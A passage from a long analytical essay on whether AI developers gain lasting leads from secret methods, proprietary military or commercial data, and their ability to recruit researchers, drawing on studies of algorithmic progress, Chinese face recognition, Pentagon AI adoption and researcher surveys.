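The slope *k* measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. The average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of *e^(0.297/0.168)*, or about six. But the three families gave quite different slopes, and the possible yearly factors ranged from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

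The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post applies the first approach to models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate across score levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgment was about 60-fold. As a check, the post compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart, the later of which was better and took about a tenth of the computation.

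A commenter objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 inflated the result because their developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous computation. Leaving both out lowered the average to 44-fold but didn't change the median. Rates for individual score levels still ranged from about 2 to 30,000, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The researcher guessed 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the rate was between 2 and 200.

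These rates measure catching up, meaning how quickly the resources needed for a capability fall once somebody has it. They include the help followers get from distillation and from knowing the goal is achievable. A leader gets neither, so its own methods may improve more slowly.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It also notes that the threefold estimate assumed every lab had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is a serious problem here because a field-wide average can't show how much one company's secret methods help it.

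### Gains that grow with computing power

A yearly rate also suggests that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of their computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Most of the changes they tried reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings didn't grow with scale.

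Compared with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so a developer aiming at the harder target gained 3.7 times as much from it. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text also saved more as models grew. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the better rule accounted for 88% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale.

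Google published the first paper and DeepMind the second. Small developers could read both, but on this evidence the developers with the most chips benefited most. Publication could therefore leave rich developers further ahead, even though it gives everyone the same knowledge.

The calculation extrapolates a long way, from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters to training runs many thousands of times larger. It leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else discovered after 2023. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, and that better data would explain this more easily.

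### Converting months into chips

If methods improve *g*-fold a year, a developer using methods that are *t* months old needs

*g^(t/12)*

times as much computation for the same result. Setting this equal to ten gives the number of months of better methods that would offset a tenfold advantage in computing power:

*t = 12 × ln 10 / ln g*

| Estimate | Improvement a year | Computation needed with methods six months old | Months of better methods worth a tenfold advantage |
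|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 1.4× | 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.7× | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2.4× | 15 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.2× | 12 |
| MIRI, median for catching up | 16× | 4.0× | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average for catching up | 60× | 7.7× | 7 |

If methods become three to six times as efficient each year, a developer that keeps its methods secret for six months gains as much as it would from having 1.7 to 2.4 times the chips. That is worth a lot of money to a company with a large computing budget, but it is far too little to offset a tenfold disadvantage in chips. To do that, a small developer would have to stay 15 to 25 months ahead in methods.

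Like Aschenbrenner's multiples, these factors apply only if the follower learns nothing new in the meantime. If half of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, were public, a six-month lead in the remaining secrets would amount to a factor of about 1.6 at the sixfold rate, rather than 2.4.

The catch-up rates can be used to estimate how long a gap in computing power might last, but not the value of a leader's secrets. At 16- to 60-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in seven to ten months, which is towards the long end of the measured lags of open models. A shortage of chips could therefore explain much of those lags even if the leaders had no secrets, though the calculation doesn't show that it does.

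### Chips as a source of secrets

The conversion treats methods and computing power as separate advantages, but a company needs chips to find out which methods work. Epoch AI reports that AI labs use most of their computing power for experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that would greatly improve a large model may also look unremarkable in a small test. A developer that lacks the computing power for large tests will therefore sometimes choose the wrong method.

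If companies find their methods through large experiments, some of what looks like secret method is computing power spent earlier. Mertens and colleagues counted the computation behind each finished model but not the experiments that preceded it. An efficient method would therefore count as secret method in their figures even if it took a great deal of computation to find. A company's lead could come from secrets that it needed a lot of computing power to discover.

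*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence that the link between computing power and new methods is looser than this. It estimates how much computation went into developing 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if every developer had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot adopted, also came from a researcher with no large model of his own.

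Barnett also found that among the methods that did need significant resources, the amount needed doubled every year. He could count only publicly known methods, used in two models whose developers described them in detail. The secrets of OpenAI or Anthropic may have taken far more computation to find. I think the reply is partly right, because chips help most with choosing among ideas and making them work at full scale, and less with coming up with them.

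### Telling the two apart

One test is whether a company with plenty of chips but without the leaders' methods can catch up. xAI, founded in 2023, had a model by 2025 that scored level with OpenAI's o3 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, although Epoch AI thinks xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size. This suggests that money can bring a newcomer close to the frontier. Google lost the lead in 2026, which suggests that a well-funded company can still fall behind if it works on the wrong things. Neither case isolates the effect of secrecy, though, and xAI could hire people who knew its rivals' methods.

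A sudden change in chips alone would be more informative. If a Chinese developer gained ten times the computing power and caught up as soon as it finished one new training run, its methods can't have been far behind, but if it first needed another year of experiments, they were far behind. A leak of methods to a developer whose chip supply stayed the same would test how much difference methods make on their own.

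The cleanest test would be to train different companies' recipes with the same amounts of computation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Patel and Han, compares recipes from different years instead. They combined a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of training text from each year. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the quality of their text. The result also makes it harder to separate methods from chips, because a company can keep a good dataset secret, like a method, but can often buy one, like chips.

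A leading lab could run the same experiment on its own recipe and an open rival's, testing each at the leader's computing budget and at a tenth of it. If the leader's recipe lost most of its advantage at the smaller budget, the lead would depend mainly on computing power. If it still beat the rival's recipe easily at both budgets, the secrets would be worth protecting. OpenAI or Anthropic could run this test today against a recipe DeepSeek has published, but an outsider could test only DeepSeek's recipe.

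## Whether specialised military and proprietary needs produce better AI

Developers can buy much of the data they need to train a model, but some data belongs to a single organisation. An air force has recordings of foreign radars, and a drug company has results from decades of unpublished experiments. Such organisations also have problems that nobody else would pay to solve. If their data and problems lead to better AI, they could get ahead of researchers who publish openly without doing better general research.

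American missile and space programmes once did something similar for computer chips, as demanding customers whose orders started the industry. In 1962, when an integrated circuit cost about $50, the US government bought American manufacturers' entire output, according to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971. These orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed to cut costs. By 1968 the average price was a little over $2, and the government was buying only 37% of the output.

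The case against specialised AI is that general models keep overtaking it. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can spend far more on training than one with a single customer, and skills that a model learns in one field often help it in another. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that specialised functions are giving way to more general systems, and that general-purpose inventions have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, which its makers intended for merchant ships, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in this argument.

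A simple inequality shows when specialising pays. Suppose an organisation takes a general model that is *m* months behind the best one and trains it further on its own data. The extra training adds *b* points on the task it cares about, while the best general models improve on that task by *p* points a month. The specialised model is ahead only if

*b > p × m*

As a hypothetical example, if the data adds 8 points and general models gain one point a month, an organisation that starts from a five-month-old model is 3 points ahead of the latest general model, while one that starts from a year-old model is 4 points behind. The benefit *b* can also shrink, because general models may learn the same things from public sources. It lasts longest when the data has only one owner.

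### Government data and Chinese face recognition

The best evidence that a state's data can help AI companies comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied firms that train face-recognition software on enormous numbers of faces seen from different angles. Chinese police collect such pictures with street cameras, and a firm that wins a police contract usually gets access to the pictures. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

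A police contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, so comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of the data. Beraja and colleagues instead compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many high-resolution cameras per person with firms whose first came from an area with few. They matched 28,023 contracts to face-recognition firms and used a government register to count the software products each firm released before and after its first contract.

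Three years after a contract from an area with few cameras, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before the contract, after adjusting for industry-wide trends. A firm with a contract from an area with many cameras had released a further 1.9, equal to 20.2% of its output before the contract. It had also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had released software at similar rates before their contracts, so the data probably caused at least part of the difference.

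The firms gained because they could use the same data for government and commercial work. A company could train an algorithm to track a suspect from camera to camera, then adapt it for a shop that wanted to track customers. A classified programme forbids this kind of reuse, so the study supports giving companies access to government data much more than it supports a secret laboratory. The data also mattered less than the contract, since about three-quarters of the growth in commercial products appeared even among firms that worked where cameras were scarce.

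The number of cameras is only a rough guide to the data a firm received, and the number of products does not show how accurate they were. The study also did not compare Chinese firms with foreign ones, so it cannot show how many months of lead the data gave them. *AI-tocracy*, a related paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, finds that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more face recognition, and argues that these purchases stimulated innovation beyond the uses that benefited the state directly. Few private customers would have paid to watch whole cities, so this is an example of the claimed mechanism, in which specialised needs lead to advances in AI.

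### What the US Air Force got by asking

A customer with unusual needs may not know what technology would meet them. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways the US Air Force gave small research awards to companies. Under the conventional method, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran competitions in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. "Open" here refers to the choice of topic, not to publishing the results.

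Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the combined ranking determined the winners. Firms just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so later differences between them are mostly due to the award. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

| Effect of winning on the chance of | Open topic | Specified topic |
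|---|---|---|
| A later defence contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |

The result on defence contracts matters most for military technology, because the armed forces can adopt an invention from this programme only by signing another contract outside it. Only about one firm in six got such a contract, so a rise of 11.4 points is large. Winning an award on a specified topic mainly made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme.

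The open competitions attracted younger firms, many from places like Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues also found benefits among firms that had previously applied for specified topics, which suggests that the different mix of firms doesn't fully explain the competitions' success. Even within the conventional programme, winning an award on a more loosely worded topic led to more patents. Howell and colleagues think open topics worked because companies could offer the military something they were already developing for civilian customers, which the military had not known to ask for. Anduril, now a large maker of military drones and software, got its first government contract through one of these competitions.

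The study is fairly strong evidence against the idea that tightly specified military needs produce better technology, but it covers small, early awards from a programme with no classified projects. A large secret programme with its own data might do better, and some valuable military parts would never attract an investor or earn a patent. The study also covers all kinds of technology, not just AI.

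### Technology that comes from civilian companies

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked how long a military lead in AI would last. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, and contrasted it with stealth technology, which is purely military. If civilian companies drive AI forward and armies use much the same algorithms, other armies can get them too, and the first army to use them has only a short lead. He illustrated the overlap with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, because software that labels holiday photographs performs the same basic task.

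Horowitz also described the opposite case, in which the most important military uses of AI might have no civilian equivalent. Rivals generally find it harder to copy technology that comes from military research alone, so the first country to develop it would have a longer lead. Expensive computing could have the same effect if only the richest countries and companies could afford to compete.

In his view, a military's lead also depends on what it does with an invention. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and transformed naval warfare. By the definitions used for AI developers, Britain led in discovery but lost its lead in use.

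Horowitz was writing about systems that each perform one task, before language models could do many kinds of office work and programming. These models have strengthened his argument about AI's commercial origin, because an army and its rivals can now all get help with planning, translation and software from a single civilian product.

### Specialised models against general ones

GPT-4, a general-purpose model, has outscored specialised models on some financial and medical questions. In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained partly on four decades of the company's own financial documents. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared its published results with GPT-4's. On questions that required calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT had scored 43% and GPT-4 scored up to 76%.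 In medicine, Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on a set of American medical licensing questions, and Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 with carefully designed prompts and no specialised medical training.

General models have since overtaken more impressive specialised systems. In July 2024, two mathematical systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary English within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. Google had given this version extra mathematical training, so it was still partly specialised.

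Most successful specialised models are now built by training a general model further. In 2025 Google trained an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters on medical material, which raised its score on medical licensing questions from about 75% to 88%. DeepSeek's much larger R1 scored about 3 points higher without such training, but Google said its model cost about a tenth as much to run. A small model that performs nearly as well as a big one is useful to a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers.

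The company EdgeRunner AI reports a similar result for soldiers. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn military documents into 1.6 million questions and answers. They trained a small open-weight model, released by OpenAI in August 2025, on this material and compared it with GPT-5, at the time one of the best closed models, on four sets of military questions. Another AI model graded the answers.

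They report errors on a scale where 100 is the number GPT-5 made at medium reasoning effort. The table gives the results at the highest reasoning effort.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5 errors | EdgeRunner errors | Statistically clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and other combat roles | 180 | 110 | 72 | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 90 | 152 | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 157 | 143 | None |
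| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 99 | 94 | EdgeRunner |

Across all three settings, EdgeRunner's model won three comparisons, lost two and tied seven. A tie means only that the test was too small to show a difference, though FitzGerald and colleagues call the overall result parity. At the medium setting, for example, their model made about 32% more errors than GPT-5 in combat medicine, and that counted as a tie. EdgeRunner also made the tests itself and keeps them secret for national security reasons, though American service members and officials can ask to audit them. It produced three of the four tests with an adapted version of the process that had generated its training data, and officers then checked the questions. GPT-5 also seems to have answered without reference material, whereas an army would be more likely to give a general model the relevant manual.

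The specialised training taught the model facts but did not improve its reasoning. Results got worse when the researchers added examples of worked reasoning to the training data. The model's advantage is that it runs on a laptop without a connection to a data centre. An enemy might cut that connection or destroy the data centre, and a soldier would then have no access to GPT-5, so a slightly worse model may be the best one available. The model therefore has a lead in this particular use, but it depends on a general model that OpenAI gave away.

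### The drug designer that nobody else can test

The strongest proprietary example is in biology. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that helped develop AlphaFold 3, announced a more powerful system called IsoDDE. Its 27-page report gives results but almost no information about how to build an equivalent, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Only the company and any partners it gives access to can use the system.

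The hardest part of this work is predicting how a possible drug attaches to a protein when neither resembles anything in the training data. One public benchmark groups its test cases by how closely they resemble that data. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) gives the company's figures as a 50% success rate, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3's. The company also says that IsoDDE predicts how tightly a drug binds more accurately than slow physics-based simulations.

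On a test of how antibodies attach to their targets, Isomorphic Labs reports that its newer system made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, an open model from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These figures imply that AlphaFold 3 made over eight times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2. If so, open developers were far behind AlphaFold 3 on this task, although they had come close to matching it on others.

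These claims rest on the company's own results, which no independent group has replicated, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. *STORM* (2026), a paper about a rival method for predicting binding, excludes IsoDDE from its comparisons because Isomorphic Labs has not disclosed its training data. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from a better method or from more relevant training examples.

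Outside scientists still took the results seriously. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds open versions of AlphaFold, told the magazine that the work was a major advance and its performance on unfamiliar molecules suggested "something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo of Takeda, a drug company, noted that Isomorphic Labs had been seeking access to other companies' private protein structures, so outsiders couldn't tell how much such data had contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still getting large gains from public data.

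By July there was some evidence for Corso's view. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes an open system, OpenDDE, that matches the accuracy reported for IsoDDE on several benchmarks. It appeared five months after IsoDDE was announced, although Isomorphic Labs had told its rivals little beyond the scores. But the work concentrated on how proteins attach to each other and to antibodies. The paper makes no such claim about how small-molecule drugs attach to proteins or how tightly they bind, the results that most impressed scientists in February. IsoDDE may still have been ahead on these tasks in November, nine months after the announcement.

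Isomorphic Labs' partnerships with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson give it hard problems and a reason to keep its methods secret, which fits the claim that proprietary needs can drive better AI. But academics and non-profit groups are working on the same problems in public, which contradicts the further claim that the open field has no reason to do the work. The company also started with AlphaFold 3 and access to Google's expertise, so its customers' needs can't fully explain the quality of its AI.

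A drug company judges the designs by whether they become medicines. In a statement about raising $5 billion in November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentioned positive preclinical results, but human trials had not yet begun. A competitor with a less accurate model could still produce a successful drug first.

### What the American military uses

The US Department of Defense has secret data, unusual problems and more research money than any other American agency, yet in 2026 it was getting its general-purpose AI from the same companies as everyone else. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and a government version of Grok, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and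 ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three can handle sensitive but unclassified information.

Officials said at the launch that the other models would follow soon, but they took almost nine months. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing. At the recent rate of one new model every 51 days, the leading laboratories could have released five in that time. Each month of approval adds to *m* in the earlier inequality, so the military's own data has to add more before its version is better than what the public can buy.

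Claude was one of the few language models approved for classified networks until the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use. By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work with Claude to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that relying on one model had been a mistake in any case, because the leader changes every month or even every week. The department's switch to other companies' models, like the contracts it gave four AI companies in 2025, suggests that it has no better model of its own.

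Michael also said that people using Maven, which now runs on commercial language models, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. He was defending a decision he had a part in, so his account is weak evidence about the models. But the quick change of supplier suggests that the military had not built much that worked with only one company's model.

Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said the department was far behind in using what it had bought, and claimed to do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. Government staff could not connect their own programs to GenAI.mil, build agents that carry out tasks, or let a model into their email. One anonymous official's estimate proves little about the average and may be exaggerated, but these restrictions are a plausible cause of the gap, and they have nothing to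 do with the quality of the underlying models. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

A military version of a model can refuse fewer requests than the public one. TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI* describes a contract document that called for specialised national-security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft whose wording it rejected, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract. If a developer supplied such a model, a soldier could use it for things the public could not, such as planning an attack. That advantage would come from removing a restriction, without any advance in research.

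### Teaching a model secrets

Secret data should be the military's greatest advantage over companies, but secrecy makes it hard to use. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and let each person see only what their job requires. A model trained on documents from many compartments stores what it learns across its weights, and nobody can reliably make it withhold particular facts from particular users. So an analyst working on Iraq might get the names of agents in China by asking the right questions. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, says that a report of Pentagon discussions about training on secret data drew immediate criticism.

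An agency could train a separate model for each combination of compartments, but even 10 compartments allow 1,023 combinations. If staff used just 50 of them, the agency would have to maintain 50 models and retrain them all whenever it switched to a better general model. It could instead train a single model on every compartment and restrict it to people with access to all of them, but then hardly anybody could use it.

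Most agencies therefore keep the secrets outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library that contains only documents the user may see. It gives the relevant passages to a general model on secure servers, and the model uses them to write an answer. The system can then delete the exchange, so the model retains nothing. An agency can also replace the model without changing the library, which is useful because the leader in AI changes so often.

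Retrieval gives a model facts, but much less of the skill it might gain by training on thousands of examples. If an analyst wants to know how many ships are in the Persian Gulf, the latest report is enough. But no document explains how to recognise a new kind of submarine from faint sounds, so a navy would have to train a model on its own recordings, and outsiders without such recordings would struggle to match it. Compartments also cause less trouble for a sonar model, since it can classify sounds without any information about agents' identities. The case for a secret military lead is therefore much stronger for sensors and weapons than for office work or intelligence reports.

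### Open-weight models in armies

Chinese military researchers have relied on general models too, including American ones. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama. They adapted it for military questions with about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny dataset by the standards of the field. They claimed that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4 but did not explain how they measured this. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban in China. Days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama as well.

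DeepSeek has since become the more obvious choice. In October 2025 Reuters described about a dozen Chinese army procurement notices that mentioned its models, and a military vehicle from the state-owned manufacturer Norinco that could drive itself with the help of DeepSeek's technology. Procurement notices show what an army wants to buy, and manufacturers tend to advertise popular software, so neither the notices nor the vehicle's publicity shows how well the systems work. China's army may also have better models that it keeps secret.

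An army has good reasons to prefer a downloaded model even if it is some months behind the best ones. It can run the model on its own computers, train it on secret data and keep using it even if the developer objects. The Pentagon had to move its classified work when its relationship with Anthropic broke down, but Meta could not withdraw copies of Llama that people had already downloaded. Products like EdgeRunner's give American forces the same independence. Open-weight models give many armies a similar starting point, as Horowitz's argument about commercial technology would predict. Any lasting difference between those armies has to come from data, weapons and training.

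### When a narrow lead becomes a general one

An organisation can lead the world in one application while being years behind in general AI. IsoDDE can't write software, and the best sonar model couldn't help with a legal contract. Little of a narrow lead may carry over to general AI. The Chinese face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, helped by state contracts, were among the country's most celebrated AI companies in the late 2010s, but the Chinese models closest to the frontier in 2025 and 2026 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

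A narrow lead in programming or hacking could affect who leads in AI overall. A lead in programming speeds up a developer's own AI research, and a state could use a lead in hacking to steal another developer's model weights.

Specialised work can also produce resources that are useful for other purposes. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade shares and kept its methods secret. By 2021 the fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for its own research, before American export controls stopped such sales. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could then start DeepSeek as a general AI laboratory with chips, money and engineers that most newcomers lacked. The trading models would have been little use for building a chatbot. A defence agency could gain a lead in general AI in the same way, but only if it assigned its best people and computers to problems with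 no particular military purpose.

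## Where researchers choose to work

A laboratory gains little from secret data and a large budget if it can't hire people who can use them. Few researchers can improve a frontier model, and those who can may have several employers to choose from. If the best of them insist on publishing, or refuse to work for armed forces, a laboratory that keeps its research secret has to pay more than an open one or accept weaker staff.

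### What scientists would give up to publish

Comparing average salaries at companies that let scientists publish and companies that don't hides how much pay scientists give up to publish, because abler scientists tend to get better offers of every kind. Suppose one biologist can earn $120,000 at a company that allows publishing or $140,000 at one that doesn't, while a weaker biologist's only offer is $90,000 from another company that doesn't. The job that allows publishing pays more than the $115,000 average of the other two, even though the first biologist would give up $20,000 to take it.

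*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received. Jobs more oriented toward science paid less, even among non-academic employers. This pattern appeared only when comparing offers made to the same person.

In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering about hypothetical jobs. According to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), the median student wanted 18% more pay to accept a job that ruled out publishing, but 24% put no value on publishing. Over a third of the students most likely to go into industrial research would have given up publishing for no extra pay.

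A company that can choose whom to hire can pay less than the median price, but it may get less able researchers. If it needs only one candidate in five, it can hire entirely from the 24% who don't care about publishing. However, students who thought themselves very able, or who trained at top universities, wanted more money to stop publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach concluded that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

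Apple was famous for secrecy, and many people in AI thought this was why it struggled to hire researchers. Apple seems to have come to agree. In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had recently become its head of AI research, told a conference audience that Apple's staff could now publish. Its first paper, on training with artificial images, came out that month. Permission to publish may have helped Apple recruit some well-known researchers later, but the company didn't become a leader in language models. In January 2026 it agreed to base its own models on Google's Gemini.

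OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a company can publish very little about its best methods and still attract top researchers. An obvious explanation is that they pay researchers enough to make up for it. If a laboratory employed 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and had to pay them all the median premium of 18%, secrecy would cost it $180 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest an average of about a thousand times that amount each in 2026. But the 18% comes from students considering ordinary salaries. Someone who is already rich might want far more than that to give up publishing, or might no longer care.

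### Why closed laboratories recruit well

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed the careers of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Among them, the share working in academia three years after finishing a doctorate fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. The share working at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5% to 11%.

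These companies found many of their recruits through open publications. One leading conference publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers, so Miserocchi and colleagues could compare accepted and rejected authors whose papers had similar scores. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Students who want to join a secretive company therefore have good reason to publish first, and the company relies on conferences run by others to identify recruits.

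Five years after they moved, the recruits' output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to researchers who took tenure-track university jobs, and their output in other areas of computer science by about 65%. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year this way. That may be too high, because some researchers probably publish a burst of papers when they hope to attract a company. The estimate also doesn't account for the papers' value, and the recruits' output of highly cited AI papers rose. The study has not yet been peer-reviewed. It ends in 2023 and leaves OpenAI and Anthropic out of its list of top companies, so it provides little evidence about today's most secretive employers.

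Even researchers who value publishing can care more about pay or computing power. In 2025, companies competing for the most sought-after researchers offered packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Universities cannot match that pay or offer 100,000 GPUs for experiments. Closed companies also let their researchers build a reputation without publishing. Curi describes loose rules that allow them to boast about their work and criticise competitors on the social network X.

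Google's recent losses show that secrecy mattered little in some researchers' decisions about where to work. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Employees who spoke to Nolan blamed aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich when OpenAI and Anthropic went public. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and all of them said that having to catch up again had damaged morale. Google DeepMind's embargo on some papers may have added to the frustration, but people who mainly wanted to publish would have been unlikely to choose OpenAI or Anthropic.

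Google had tried to keep its staff with large bonuses. In 2024 it reportedly spent $2.7 billion on a deal with Shazeer's start-up that brought him back, but he stayed for less than two years. When pay is this high, researchers seem to care a lot about whether their employer is ahead. A lead therefore helps a company recruit, and the people it recruits help it keep the lead, whether or not it publishes its research.

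Researchers who publish well may also not be the ones a laboratory needs most. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Shao interviewed Lambert, who had visited most of the leading Chinese developers. Lambert had seen some successful academics adapt well to building language models, while others kept looking for abstract theories and usually improved the model less. The work requires people to absorb a lot of detail, find what is holding the model back and fix it. Lambert thought Chinese laboratories did this well partly because they employed many students, who had few other commitments and cared less about personal credit.

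He admitted that this was an oversimplification, and company press officers had sat in on many of his meetings. He also thought Chinese laboratories were better suited to following a proven idea than to inventing a new one. If he is right, giving up scientists who want to publish hurts a laboratory that follows proven ideas less than it hurts a company seeking the next breakthrough.

### What researchers say about military work

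Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people they contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent considered two of three kinds of military research and said whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country doing it.

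The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI professionals at American companies about their willingness to work on Defense Department projects (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). The researchers emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and got 160 replies. They showed each person one of several imaginary contracts with the department, chosen at random, that their employer might bid for.

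| Survey | Kind of project | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly opposed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed |
| Aiken and colleagues | Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 86% willing |
| Aiken and colleagues | Predicting extreme weather for relief abroad, with allies | 81% willing |
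| Aiken and colleagues | Augmented-reality headsets for US soldiers in battle | 42% willing |

The percentages in the second survey come from very small groups. Only 19 people considered the American headset project, so 42% is eight people. But the difference between disaster relief and the battlefield is too large to be easily explained by chance, and it agrees with the first survey in showing that researchers care a lot about what a military project is for.

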